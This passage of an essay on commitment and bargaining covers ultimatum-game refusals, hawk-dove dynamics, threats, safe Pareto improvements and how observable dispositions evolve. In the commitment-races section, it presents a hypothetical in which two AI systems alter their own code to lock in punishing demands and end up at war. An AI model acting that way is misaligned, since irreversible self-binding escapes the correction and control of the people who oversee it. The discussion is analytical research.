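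Looking angry can also backfire. In *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, proposers offered less to responders with angry or disgusted faces than to those with neutral ones, and offered the most to those who looked happy. Van Kleef and colleagues had found the opposite in a negotiation task, where people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. *Shall I Show My Emotions?* attributes such differences to the context and to the target of the emotion. The demand may also matter. Proposers in the one-dollar game could see exactly what would satisfy the angry responder, but a proposer who sees only a scowl can't tell what would help, and may take it as hostility if they haven't yet done anything wrong.

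Expressing anger can also weaken the threat to refuse an unfair offer. Responders refuse such offers less often if they can send the proposer a message saying what they think of him. Complaining costs them less than refusing, and it seems to satisfy part of the same urge. A proposer who knows this might make an unfair offer and put up with the complaint.

Most responders outside the laboratory do not announce their demands, so a proposer must guess who has a temper. People can do this to some extent. Van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Predictably Angry* (2017), photographed responders before they knew what game they would play. Observers who were shown the photographs two at a time did better than chance at picking the person who later rejected a low offer.

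### A larger share or a larger sum

Unlike a trustee's guilt, a responder's stubbornness adds nothing to the total. Her gain comes out of the proposer's share, so he avoids her when he can, and whether her disposition benefits her depends on how often he can. Suppose he knows that her minimum is 2, and in a proportion *m* of cases he can go to someone who accepts 1. She gets 2 when he can't go elsewhere and nothing when he can, an average of 2(1 − *m*). A responder who accepts 1 gets at least 1 whenever a proposer comes to her. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if *m* is below one half, and the limit is lower if the easygoing responder also gets the proposers that the stubborn one loses.

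A readiness to refuse doesn't have to serve fairness. A mafia boss who burns down a shop because the protection payment was too small gains from his reputation just as the responder who turns down 1 euro does, though he is probably much richer than the shopkeeper. People's idea of a fair share also tends to suit them. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) had players divide chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Players gave more chips to the one who valued them less, although a norm aimed at making the group better off would favor the other player.

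A responder's stubbornness can create wealth, however. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) studied a game in which one player can keep 60 kronor or invest them. If she invests, the 60 kronor become 100, and the other player proposes how to divide them. She can accept the proposal or refuse it and leave both with nothing. A calculating investor would accept almost any offer, so she expects a tiny one and keeps her 60. But if the other player knows that she will refuse anything below 70, he offers 70 and keeps 30, and both are better off than if she had not invested.

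Here the investor needs more than half of the 100 kronor to recover what she put in. A dislike of unequal shares would never make her demand that much, so she would do so only if she were angry at losing her investment. In the experiment, investors who could threaten to refuse low offers invested more often and received better offers. Letting the other player make promises worked even better, perhaps because keeping a promise destroys nothing, while both players lose everything when a threat fails. Threats are also riskier when both players can make them, because neither may back down.

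### Other explanations of refusal

Commitment is only one possible explanation for why people refuse money. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) proposed that refusals survive because they are mistakes that cost the responder little. If a proposer offers 1 euro out of 10 to a responder who would have accepted 2, and she refuses, she loses 1 euro and he loses the 8 he could have kept by offering 2. Proposers will therefore learn to avoid such offers faster than responders learn to accept them. As low offers become rarer, the habit of refusing them costs even less, and new errors keep introducing people with the habit. Rand and colleagues (2013) got realistic figures from a related evolutionary model, with offers of 30% to 50% and minimum demands of 25% to 40%. Selection in their model is weak, meaning that earning more money has only a small effect on an individual's number of offspring.

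Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that both results come mostly from the way mutation works in the models. In Rand and colleagues' simulation, a mutant's offer and minimum demand can each be anything from zero to the whole sum, and average half of it. Selection keeps offers and demands in the rest of the population well below half, so mutants keep raising the averages. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let mutants differ from their parents by at most 10 percentage points, offers and demands fell substantially.

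Making selection weaker still reproduces the original figures, but this proves little. With no selection at all, the averages drift around 50%, so choosing the right strength of selection can produce any lower figure. Very weak selection also produces the wrong pattern of variation. At any moment nearly everyone in the simulation behaves alike, but that behavior changes greatly over time. Real experiments find a lot of variation within each population and much less between them.

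Akdeniz and van Veelen also tested the idea that people want only money but sometimes make mistakes, mostly inexpensive ones, and pooled data from earlier experiments contradict it. Such people would accept an offer of nothing half the time, since it makes no difference to them, and any larger offer more than half the time. In the data, responders refused more than half of the offers of nothing, and more than half of the offers at some low positive amounts.

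Their last test covers all of these models. If refusing can only lose money, a minimum demand of zero should be the most common, and higher minimums should be steadily rarer. But in experiments that asked people for their minimum in advance, fewer people named one below 25% than one between 25% and 50%. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that an explanation can work only if refusing, or being known to refuse, sometimes brings a benefit.

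This is a good argument that refusals are not mistakes, but they could bring several kinds of benefit. A responder who will meet the same proposer again can refuse today to get a better offer tomorrow, and may carry the habit into a laboratory. But people can tell a one-off game from a repeated one, a difficulty that also arises in explaining kindness to strangers. Also, if two people take turns as proposer, taking everything on alternate days leaves them about as well off as splitting the money daily, so refusals would achieve little. When Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers see how responders had behaved before, responders demanded more, evidently because they understood the value of a tough reputation. But they also refused low offers when nobody could see their record, so calculation does not fully explain their refusals.

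Another possibility is that people bring to the game preferences that evolved for helping relatives. Selection of that kind could make a person care about someone else's welfare, or even wish them harm, but it doesn't explain why the person's attitude would switch depending on which of the two has more money.

Schank and Miller (2026), in a paper also titled *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, offer the newest rival explanation. They simulated agents that live in groups, reproduce only once they have gathered enough resources, and must wait between births. The simulations produced generous offers, and the gap that experiments find between offers and the least that responders will accept, only when agents both lived in groups and had to wait between births. Schank and Miller agree that weak selection and frequent mutation can't explain all the data. They attribute their result to how group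 life and spaced births change what agents lose by making or refusing offers, which is a different mechanism from commitment.

The commitment explanation implies that a responder who holds out receives better offers than one who doesn't. Most laboratory experiments cannot test this, because the proposer knows nothing about the responder, so refusing an offer only loses money. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's simulations, responders' minimum demands rose once proposers could sometimes tell what a responder would accept. Proposers who couldn't tell also offered more, because more responders would now refuse low offers.

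## What happens when two bound agents meet, or the binding is exploited

A responder known to refuse low offers does well against a proposer who adjusts to her, but badly against one who is just as stubborn. If two people are dividing 10 euros and each is bound to insist on 6, their demands add up to 12 and both get nothing. Either could have had 4 by giving in, and both could have had 5 by asking for half.

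### Which demands survive

Biologists model this kind of clash with the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource and doves give way. Suppose a hawk always demands 6 of the 10 euros, while a dove takes whatever a hawk leaves and splits evenly with another dove. The table shows what you would earn.

| | Other is a hawk | Other is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| You are a hawk | 0 | 6 |
| You are a dove | 4 | 5 |

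If a share *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 6(1 − *h*) on average and a dove earns 4*h* + 5(1 − *h*), or 5 − *h*. They do equally well when *h* is 1/5. Hawks spread when they are rarer than that and decline when they are more common, so the population settles at one hawk for every four doves. In one meeting out of 25, two hawks face each other and get nothing. Everybody averages 4.80 euros, less than the 5 they would get if there were no hawks. Costlier fights would raise the average. If two hawks who met lost 10 euros each, hawks would settle at one in 15 and the average would be 4.93 euros.

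This mix would not last if hawks could demand more, because a hawk who demanded 7 would average 5.60 in it. Greedy demands stop being profitable when enough people refuse them. A hawk never gets a deal among people who accept only 5 or more.

Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997) compares obstinate agents, whose demands don't depend on whom they face, with sophisticated agents, who adapt to what they expect the other side to do. When the sum to be divided is certain, selection favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half. Every bargain then ends in an equal split, because half is the most that both sides can demand and get.

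Uncertainty weakens this result. When the 10 euros turn out to be only 8, two people who each insist on 5 get nothing, while a more flexible person would have settled for 3. Ellingsen found that in sufficiently noisy settings, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains fail. His reason, given in an earlier version of the paper, is that he expects flexibility to attract greed.

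People in the laboratory also behave somewhat like hawks and doves. When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) introduced obstinate types into bargaining experiments, other subjects imitated them, and some gave way at once.

### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, which has the same structure as the hawk-dove game, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must now swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

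Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who look only at expected consequences, and don't care how a situation came about, have an incentive to commit as early as possible. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless its reputation matters enough. So the agent that commits first can largely control the one that commits later.

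An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning what the other has done, even if the other committed earlier. Somebody who discovers that the other side is bound to demand 6 does best to take 4, so he may prefer not to find out. Suppose there is a probability *c* that the other side has already committed to 6, and that two people who both wait to look will split evenly. Committing to 6 without looking earns 6(1 − *c*) on average, and looking first earns 5 − *c*. Committing without looking is therefore better when *c* is below 1/5, the same figure as for the hawks.

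Agents with well-intentioned commitments can still end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side a gain in proportion to the most it could get. When they meet years later, they go to war.

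These definitions of fairness can conflict even in simple cases. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 euros and the first has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 3.33 and 6.67, in proportion to the most each could get, which is 5 and 10. If the first agent insists on its Nash share and the second on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands total 11.67 euros, though each believes it is asking only for what is fair.

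Kokotajlo expects the problem to be worse for artificial agents than for people, who are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. If she had been able to commit to this, it might have ended very badly. An AI system might be able to make such a commitment by altering its own code.

Critics reply that racing to commit gains nothing unless somebody gives way, so nobody benefits from committing to demand 6 from a bargainer who never yields to that demand. That is true, but the other side may have committed before learning that she would refuse. He gambled that she would yield, and her firmness doesn't undo his commitment. He may even have avoided learning about her for fear that he would then give in. Her firmness does make the gamble less attractive to others in future, so the race to commit should be less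 intense where people expect resistance. How much less depends on what agents believe about each other before they meet, and there is no agreed solution to that part of the problem.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead leave itself a way out by demanding 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an agent known to back down gives the other a reason to make such a commitment, so each may prefer to stay locked in.

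### Refusing at random

A responder who accepts any offer will receive bad ones, but if she rejects every offer she considers unfair, she will lose every deal with somebody who honestly disagrees about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a compromise in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. The responder accepts an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than she thinks is fair.

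In his example, two players would get 8 each without a deal, and one of them thinks 12 each is fair. She should refuse a deal that gives her 11 and the other player 13, because accepting would reward him for having a convenient idea of fairness. But she can accept 10 for herself and 11 for him, because he would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

A reader commenting on the post suggested achieving this by refusing unfair offers some of the time. Suppose the responder considers 5 of the 10 euros fair, but the proposer tries to keep 6. If she accepts with probability 5/6, he earns 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, the same as if he had offered half. If she accepts slightly less often, he earns less than he would have by offering half. The table gives the break-even probability for greedier offers.

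| Proposer keeps | She accepts with probability | His average | Her average | Average lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

If the proposer still gets something when there is no deal, his demand should succeed with probability equal to his fair gain divided by the gain he demands, both measured from that fallback. In Yudkowsky's game, a player who demands 13 when 12 is fair and 8 is the fallback should succeed with probability (12 − 8)/(13 − 8), or 80%.

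Most mildly unfair deals still go through, but this remedy has drawbacks. If the proposer sincerely believes that he deserves 6, or is bound to demand it, the responder's refusals don't change his offer. She then averages 3.33 euros when she could have had 4, and one deal in six fails for as long as they disagree. The remedy also works only if he knows her policy, which is hard to learn from a few encounters, since one acceptance looks the same whether she always accepts or accepts five times in six.

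Random refusal also requires commitment. If the roll means she should refuse, she can still get 4 euros by accepting, so a calculating responder would ignore the die.

Another reader suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. The proposer would get 5, the responder would get 4, and they would throw away the remaining euro. This wastes less than refusing one deal in six. But a proposer who claimed 9 would still get 5, while the responder would get only 1, so he would have no reason to claim less. Other commenters therefore wanted at least a small penalty for asking too much.

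### Keeping the demands and softening the clash

A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes that are Pareto improvements however the bargaining would have gone. They called these safe because nobody has to predict who would have backed down.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert, and they will go to war if both insist on annexing it. Each could delegate the decision to a representative who may demand the desert only by sending the country's leader, without an army. If both leaders demand it, no war follows. But because a clash would do so little harm, both representatives would demand the desert more often. So each government also tells its representative to treat a clash between the leaders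 as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives then hold back as often as they would with armies. The outcome is the same as before, except that rival demands no longer lead to war, and the countries never have to agree on who deserves the desert.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) get a similar effect in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* by improving every outcome without changing the players' incentives. They use a version of Chicken and replace each payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5.

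| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

This halves every difference between payoffs, so each player should still make the choice he would have made before. The players first bind themselves to carry out whatever their pair of answers prescribes, then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery, worth −2 to each, with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. The other outcomes rely on an option that the second player would never normally choose, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The first player then pays the second a share of the 8.

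These schemes still require the players to bind themselves jointly, which people may be unable to do during a quarrel. Bargainers might demand more if they know that a clash will be mild, so DiGiovanni expects agents to join such a scheme only if they can tell that it has not raised the other side's demands. Agents might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

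DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied agents that keep their demands and propose a better outcome only if those demands clash. Under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, this fallback can leave each no worse off than if it had given in completely. Two agents who each insist on 6 of 10 euros could then get 4 each and waste 2. Each would also have got 4 by giving in, so the fallback doesn't encourage stubbornness.

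### Why people welcome promises and avoid threats

A trustor is better off if a trustee's promise binds her, so he will look for evidence that it does, and she will be glad to provide it. Someone facing a threat would rather it didn't bind the person making it, and may do better if he never receives it. An extreme example is the man in Parfit's story who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats.

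Promises and threats also cost their makers money at different times. A trustee who keeps her promise pays 4 euros every time somebody trusts her, while someone who makes a threat pays only if it fails and he has to carry it out. A reputation for anger therefore becomes expensive only when people stop heeding it.

Deafness to threats works better against someone who has not yet committed to carrying them out. If he knows beforehand that you won't hear him, he has no reason to make the threat. But someone who is already hot-tempered can't help his anger. He will refuse a low offer whether or not the proposer knew about his temper, so ignoring it just leads to conflict.

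In an invented example, a blackmailer will do 10 euros' worth of damage unless his victim pays him 4, and doing the damage costs him 1. A calculating victim pays, so the blackmailer keeps making threats. If victims pay with probability *y*, he earns 4*y* − (1 − *y*) on average, which is positive only when *y* is above 1/5. Blackmail is therefore unprofitable if victims give in less than one time in five. As with random refusal, this is costly against somebody who threatens anyway, because a victim who pays one time in five loses 8.80 euros on average, more than double the 4 she would lose by always paying.

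A bargainer who ignored every threat would go wrong in the ultimatum game, because a responder's readiness to refuse is also a threat. But a responder who refuses leaves the proposer where he would have been without a deal, while a mafia boss who burns down a shop leaves the shopkeeper much worse off than if they had never met. Yudkowsky's rule similarly tells an agent not to accept less than it would have had without a deal, unless the other side also ends up worse off than it would have been without one. This rules out giving in to blackmail.

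DiGiovanni describes a method for deflecting threats, which may suit artificial agents. Designers could give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra concern about something that matters to nobody else, such as the destruction of a worthless token. If the agent is slightly more likely to give in to threats against the token than to threats against its owner, a blackmailer will threaten the token. He can demand as much as before, but the owner loses nothing if he carries out the threat. This works only if the blackmailer believes that the agent really cares about the token.

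### Exploiting a rigid disposition

A strong conscience makes a person worth extorting. Suppose a man would feel guilt equivalent to losing 20 euros if he broke his word. A robber who finds the man's pockets empty can let him go in exchange for a promise of 20 euros tomorrow. The same promise from a victim who felt no guilt would be worthless, so the robber would have no reason to ask for it.

An exception for promises made under duress would solve this, and courts generally refuse to enforce such promises. Thomas Hobbes nevertheless held that a captive who promises a ransom is bound to pay it. His rule could help the captive, since Schelling's kidnapper would gladly release a victim whose promise he could believe. But being able to make a binding promise to a kidnapper also makes a person more profitable to kidnap.

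Anger can be exploited because other people can provoke it. It deters a proposer who will lose money if the responder refuses, but not somebody who wants her to lose her temper, such as a business rival who hopes her negotiations will collapse, or a footballer who insults an opponent to get him sent off. To stay calm whenever the person provoking her stands to gain, she would have to work out who gains before getting angry, which would make her more like a calculating agent.

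A trustee may also face circumstances that nobody foresaw. She may have promised to return 4 of her 6 euros and then find that she needs all 6 for her child's medicine. Most people would excuse her. If such emergencies are rare, the trustor can excuse her too and still profit on average, since trusting her is profitable as long as she returns the money more than three times in four.

She can exploit the exception if he can't check whether an emergency is real. Suppose real emergencies happen 10% of the time and she invents one in a fifth of the remaining cases. She then fails to repay 28% of the time, so he gets 2.88 on average and does better not to trust her. An exception that she alone can judge is safe only if her conscience also stops her from lying about it. She can reduce the temptation to lie by postponing repayment in an emergency instead of cancelling the debt, because a false excuse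 then gains her only time.

A responder's disposition can have many more exceptions and still work. If she refuses at random, she can accept an offer of 4 euros nearly five times in six, and the proposer still gains nothing by making it. This works only if he cannot predict when she will accept. If she gives in whenever her rent is due, and he knows the date, he will make his low offers then. A trustor who can predict an exception keeps his money that day, so the warning helps him and the trustee loses only one deal.

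The most damaging exceptions are those the other side can bring about and profit from. The AI that drops its demand whenever it meets an incompatible commitment has such an exception. An exception for illness is much safer, because the trustor can't make the trustee's child ill and wouldn't gain by it.

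## How often a disposition must be recognised to survive selection

An honest trustee earns 2 euros if the trustor knows that her conscience will make her return his money, while a cheat he mistakes for honest earns 6. Honest trustees would always earn more if trustors could spot every cheat, and cheats would always earn more if trustors could spot none. Most real cases lie in between, so which type earns more depends largely on observability, the probability that others correctly recognise an agent's disposition before dealing with that agent.

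Selection here means any process that makes a disposition more common when the people who have it earn higher material payoffs. Parents may pass a disposition on to their children, or people may copy their successful neighbours.

### Paying to check a partner

Frank supposed that honest people can identify one another, but that doing so lowers their payoff. The same prisoner's dilemma as before can illustrate his model. Two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Let *h* be the share of cooperators in the population, and suppose that checking a partner reduces the checker's payoff by 1.

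A cooperator who checks can wait for another cooperator, so she gets 4 − 1 = 3. A cooperator who doesn't check accepts any partner and averages 4*h*. Checking is worthwhile when 3 > 4*h*, or *h* < 3/4.

If cooperators make up less than three-quarters of the population, they all check. Defectors then deal only with one another and earn 2, so cooperators spread. If cooperators are more common than that, none of them check, and a defector earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 4*h*, where *h* is the cooperators' share of the population. This is always 2 more than a cooperator earns, so defectors spread. The population therefore settles at three cooperators for every defector. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that nobody looks out for cheats when everyone is honest, while a few honest people in a world of cheats will go to great lengths to find one another.

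When three quarters of the population are cooperators, a cooperator earns 3 on average whether or not she checks her partner. Defectors also earn 3 if two thirds of the cooperators check, which makes half the population careful cooperators, a quarter careless cooperators and a quarter defectors. A defector meets a careless cooperator one time in four and otherwise ends up with another defector, for an average of 6 × ¼ + 2 × ¾ = 3. Everybody would earn 4 if there were no defectors, so careful cooperators lose 1 to the effort of checking and careless ones lose an average of 1 by being cheated.

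If checking costs *c*, the same steps give *h* = 1 − *c*/4, so cooperators make up 90% of the population at a cost of 0.40. Once the cost reaches 2, a cooperator who checks earns no more than a defector paired with another defector, and cooperation collapses. Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* describes the opposite extreme, in which every defector is born with a letter D on his forehead. Checking would cost nothing, defectors would have to deal with each other, and they would die out.

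Cheats are rarer when they do more harm, because cooperators start checking for them sooner. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* attributes to Frank the argument that selection will favour more scrutiny when meeting a cheat does more harm. Suppose a cheated cooperator loses 4 instead of getting nothing. A careless cooperator then averages 4*h* − 4(1 − *h*), which equals 3 when *h* is 7/8.

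### Recognition in the trust game

Frank's cooperators can pay to learn a partner's type with certainty, but a trustor may have to rely on the impression the trustee makes on him. Suppose that with probability *p* he recognises whether she is honest or a cheat, and that otherwise he knows only the share *h* of trustees who are honest. An honest trustee returns 4 of the 6 euros, and a cheat returns nothing.

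The trustor trusts a trustee he recognises as honest and doesn't trust one he recognises as a cheat. If he can't tell which a trustee is, he trusts him only if *h* is above 3/4, the threshold worked out earlier.

When honest trustees are that common, they always get the money and earn 2. A cheat gets it only if the trustor fails to recognise her, so she earns 6(1 − *p*). Honesty pays better when

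2 > 6(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

If trustors recognise trustees more than two thirds of the time, honest trustees replace all the cheats. If they recognise them less often, cheats spread until the honest share falls to three quarters.

The share of honest trustees doesn't fall below 3/4. If it did, trustors would refuse everyone they didn't recognise, so cheats would earn nothing while honest trustees still earned 2 whenever they were recognised. Honesty would then recover even if *p*, the chance of being recognised, were tiny. At 3/4, trustors break even on average by trusting an unrecognised trustee. The two types earn the same, an average of 3*p*, if trustors trust unrecognised trustees with probability *p*/(2(1 − *p*)). With *p* at 50%, trustors trust half of the unrecognised trustees, and a trustee averages 1.50. With *p* at 10%, they trust one in 18, and the average is 0.30.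 Honesty survives in both cases, but honest trustees earn little when recognition is rare, because most trustors keep their money.

These thresholds depend on how much an honest trustee gives back.

| Honest trustee returns | She keeps | Observability at which honesty takes over | Honest share at which strangers get trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 2.50 | 58% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 60% |

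An honest trustee who returns less money gives up less by being honest, so honesty can survive selection even if trustors recognise it less often. But trustors also gain less from her, so they will risk their money on strangers only if nearly all strangers are honest.

Competition between trustees makes honesty easier to sustain. Suppose each trustor meets two trustees and can trust only one. He picks one he recognises as honest if he can, and otherwise chooses at random between those whose type he can't tell. In a population of honest trustees, each gets the money half the time and averages 1 euro. A rare cheat gets it only if the trustor can't tell her type or her rival's, and then only half the time, so she averages 3(1 − *p*)². She does worse than the honest trustees once *p* exceeds about 42%, compared with 67% when the trustor has no choice of partner.

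Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, also stress that people need not always detect commitment, as long as being committed sometimes brings better treatment. These calculations all treat *p* as fixed, but cheats who learned to look honest would lower it.

### Recognition in the ultimatum game

Stubborn responders face a different problem from honest trustees. Suppose a proposer with 4 euros offers either 1 or 2. A stubborn responder refuses 1 and a calculating responder accepts it. The proposer recognises the responder's type with probability *p*. When the proposer doesn't recognise it, they offer 2 only if more than a third of responders are stubborn, as explained earlier.

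If stubborn responders are rarer than that, a proposer who can't tell which type a responder is offers 1. Stubborn responders get 2 if the proposer recognises them, which happens with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise, so they average 2*p*. Calculating responders always get 1, so stubborn responders do better only if *p* is above one half.

Once more than a third of responders are stubborn, proposers offer 2 to anyone whose disposition they can't recognise. Stubborn responders then always get 2, while calculating ones get 2 − *p* on average, because proposers recognise them with probability *p* and offer only 1. Stubborn responders therefore do better at any *p* above zero.

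Honest trustees thus do well while they are rare, but cheats spread once honest trustees are common. Stubborn responders struggle to spread from small numbers when proposers read people badly, but they take over once they are common. A calculating responder then gains nothing by secretly being more flexible, since she receives the same offer of 2 as everyone else and can lose by being found out. If *p* is low, two societies with the same payoffs could end up with very different levels of stubbornness simply because one started with more stubborn people.

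Other games can support a mixture of dispositions. In *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2002) modelled a taste for revenge among people who sometimes act by mistake and sometimes misread one another, and found a range of equilibria in which vengeful and non-vengeful people coexist.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) also relies on people reading one another's dispositions. Binmore (2006), a critic of both men, points out that Gauthier proposed the idea before Frank did. Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to become a cooperative person, so he needed to know how well such people must recognise each other. His answer also works as a condition for survival under selection, since it compares what the two types earn on average.

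Gauthier called a calculating agent a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, as long as this leaves her better off than if everybody defected, and she defects against the rest. Gauthier also required roughly fair terms, which the equal payoffs here satisfy. Unlike Frank's careful cooperator, the constrained maximiser cannot choose her partner.

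Let *h* now be the share of constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, the probability that she mistakes him for her own kind and he exploits her is *e*. In all other cases both players defect and get 2.

A constrained maximiser starts from that 2. She gains 2 more when she cooperates with her own kind, and loses 2 when somebody exploits her, so she averages

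2 + 2*hm* − 2(1 − *h*)*e*.

A straightforward maximiser gains 4 when he exploits somebody, so he averages 2 + 4*he*. Constrained maximisers do better when 2*hm* exceeds 2(1 − *h*)*e* + 4*he*, and dividing both sides by 2*he* gives

*m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*h*.

With other payoffs, Gauthier's condition has two parts. Write *T* for what the exploiter gets, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for what the victim gets. Then *m*/*e* must exceed

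(*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) + [(1 − *h*)/*h*] × (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P*).

The first part compares the profit from exploiting somebody with the profit from cooperating. The second part measures how much a constrained maximiser risks by meeting exploiters, and shrinks as exploiters become rarer.

The ratio *m*/*e* is easier to interpret in terms of accuracy. If a constrained maximiser judges any partner correctly with probability *a* and acts on her judgement, the payoffs used here give the same condition with *a*/(1 − *a*) replacing *m*/*e*.

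| Share of constrained maximisers | Accuracy they need |
|---|---|
| nearly everyone | 67% |
| 3/4 | 70% |
| 1/2 | 75% |
| 1/4 | 83% |
| 1/10 | 92% |

If dispositions are recognised with 75% accuracy, constrained maximisers spread when they make up more than half of the population and disappear when they make up less. In Frank's result, by contrast, cooperators have the advantage when rare. His cooperators can keep looking until they find each other, whereas Gauthier's must deal with whomever they meet. A business partnership is closer to Frank's case, and a car breakdown in the desert is closer to Gauthier's.

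Binmore, who explains cooperation by self-interest, has little patience with either version, and writes wearily of having to answer again an argument he thought its opponents had already settled. He has no grounds to object to the algebra. The dispute is over whether people can judge strangers with anything like 70% accuracy, which experiments would have to test.

### Letting selection act on preferences

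So far each type has behaved in a fixed way, but people with a conscience weigh guilt against money. Critics have asked whether a game between such people is still a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each of two players would feel guilt equivalent to losing 3 if he defected against a cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 from cooperating. Against a defector, defecting is still better, since it yields 2 instead of 0. Each player does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game theory behind Frank's account. They argue that emotions help people settle which game they are playing, and can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

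Part of this disagreement is about which payoffs define the game. The two players are in a prisoner's dilemma if payoffs are measured in euros, but in an assurance game if they are measured in subjective utility. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) showed how to keep track of both. In their method, which economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, players choose according to what they care about, but selection depends only on what they earn.

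A trustee returns the money only if her guilt *g* is at least 4. If trustors can see *g*, trustees who reach that level earn 2 and the rest earn 0, so selection favours a *g* of 4 or more. It does not favour any particular value above 4, since a trustee with a *g* of 4 and one with a *g* of 40 both return the money and earn the same. In the ultimatum game, selection with visible dispositions makes responders ever more demanding, because a proposer who can see the least that each responder will accept offers exactly that.

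Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed that the advantage of visible preferences extends well beyond trust and bargaining. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, call the result generic, meaning it fails only in special cases.

Two traders bring *x* and *y* crates of fruit to a market, where each crate sells for 12 − *x* − *y* euros. If the second trader brings *y* crates, a first trader who cares only about money does best by bringing (12 − *y*)/2. Two such traders bring 4 crates each, the price is 4 euros, and each earns 16 euros.

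Now suppose one of them enjoys selling each crate as much as she would enjoy an extra 0.30 euros. If her rival knows this, he expects her to bring more, so he brings less. She brings 4.2 crates, he brings 3.9, the price is 3.90, and she earns 16.38. If he doesn't know, he still brings 4. She brings 4.15, the price falls to 3.85, and she earns 15.98.

The bias costs her almost nothing directly, because a small change near the most profitable quantity hardly affects profit, but the rival's retreat raises the price of every crate she sells. In almost any game where one player's choice affects the other's, some slight bias will produce a gain of this kind if the other player can see it. Players with such a bias can then invade a population that cares only about material payoffs.

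A trader gains from the bias only while others lack it. If selection acts on how much traders enjoy selling, it stops only when each values a crate at 2.40 euros more than its price. Both then bring 4.8 crates, the price drops to 2.40 euros, and each earns 11.52 euros, compared with 16 when nobody enjoyed selling. Visible dispositions can thus leave everybody poorer, as when too many bargainers are hawks.

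Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reached a more optimistic result by allowing any preferences to arise. A few newcomers among the keen traders could bring 4.8 crates when they face a keen trader but 3 when they face one another. They would earn 11.52 against keen traders, like everybody else. Against each other they would sell at a price of 6 and earn 18, so they would spread. Heller and Mohlin trace this argument to Robson (1990), who compared it to a secret handshake. An agent that doesn't care how many crates it sells could behave as the newcomers do.

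The handshake can destabilise any outcome that falls short of the largest possible total payoff, so when preferences are visible, only outcomes that reach this total, called efficient outcomes, can be stable. In the trust game, efficiency requires the sender to hand over the money. In the ultimatum game, it requires only that the responder accept the offer, so efficiency alone can't explain why responders insist on a fair share.

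The two results differ because they allow different kinds of newcomers. When newcomers can differ only in enjoying selling a little more or a little less, none can be tough with strangers and gentle with their own kind, and the traders stay poor.

Recognition doesn't have to be perfect to undermine an inefficient outcome. Dekel and colleagues found that when players nearly always see one another's preferences, an outcome in which nobody randomises must still be efficient to be stable. Even a faint chance of recognition can be enough. Suppose newcomers enter a population of defectors, recognise one another 1% of the time, and cooperate only when they do. Two players who defect earn 2 each, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 4. A newcomer who meets another then averages 2.02, and she still earns 2 against everyone else because she defects.

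### When nobody can see what others care about

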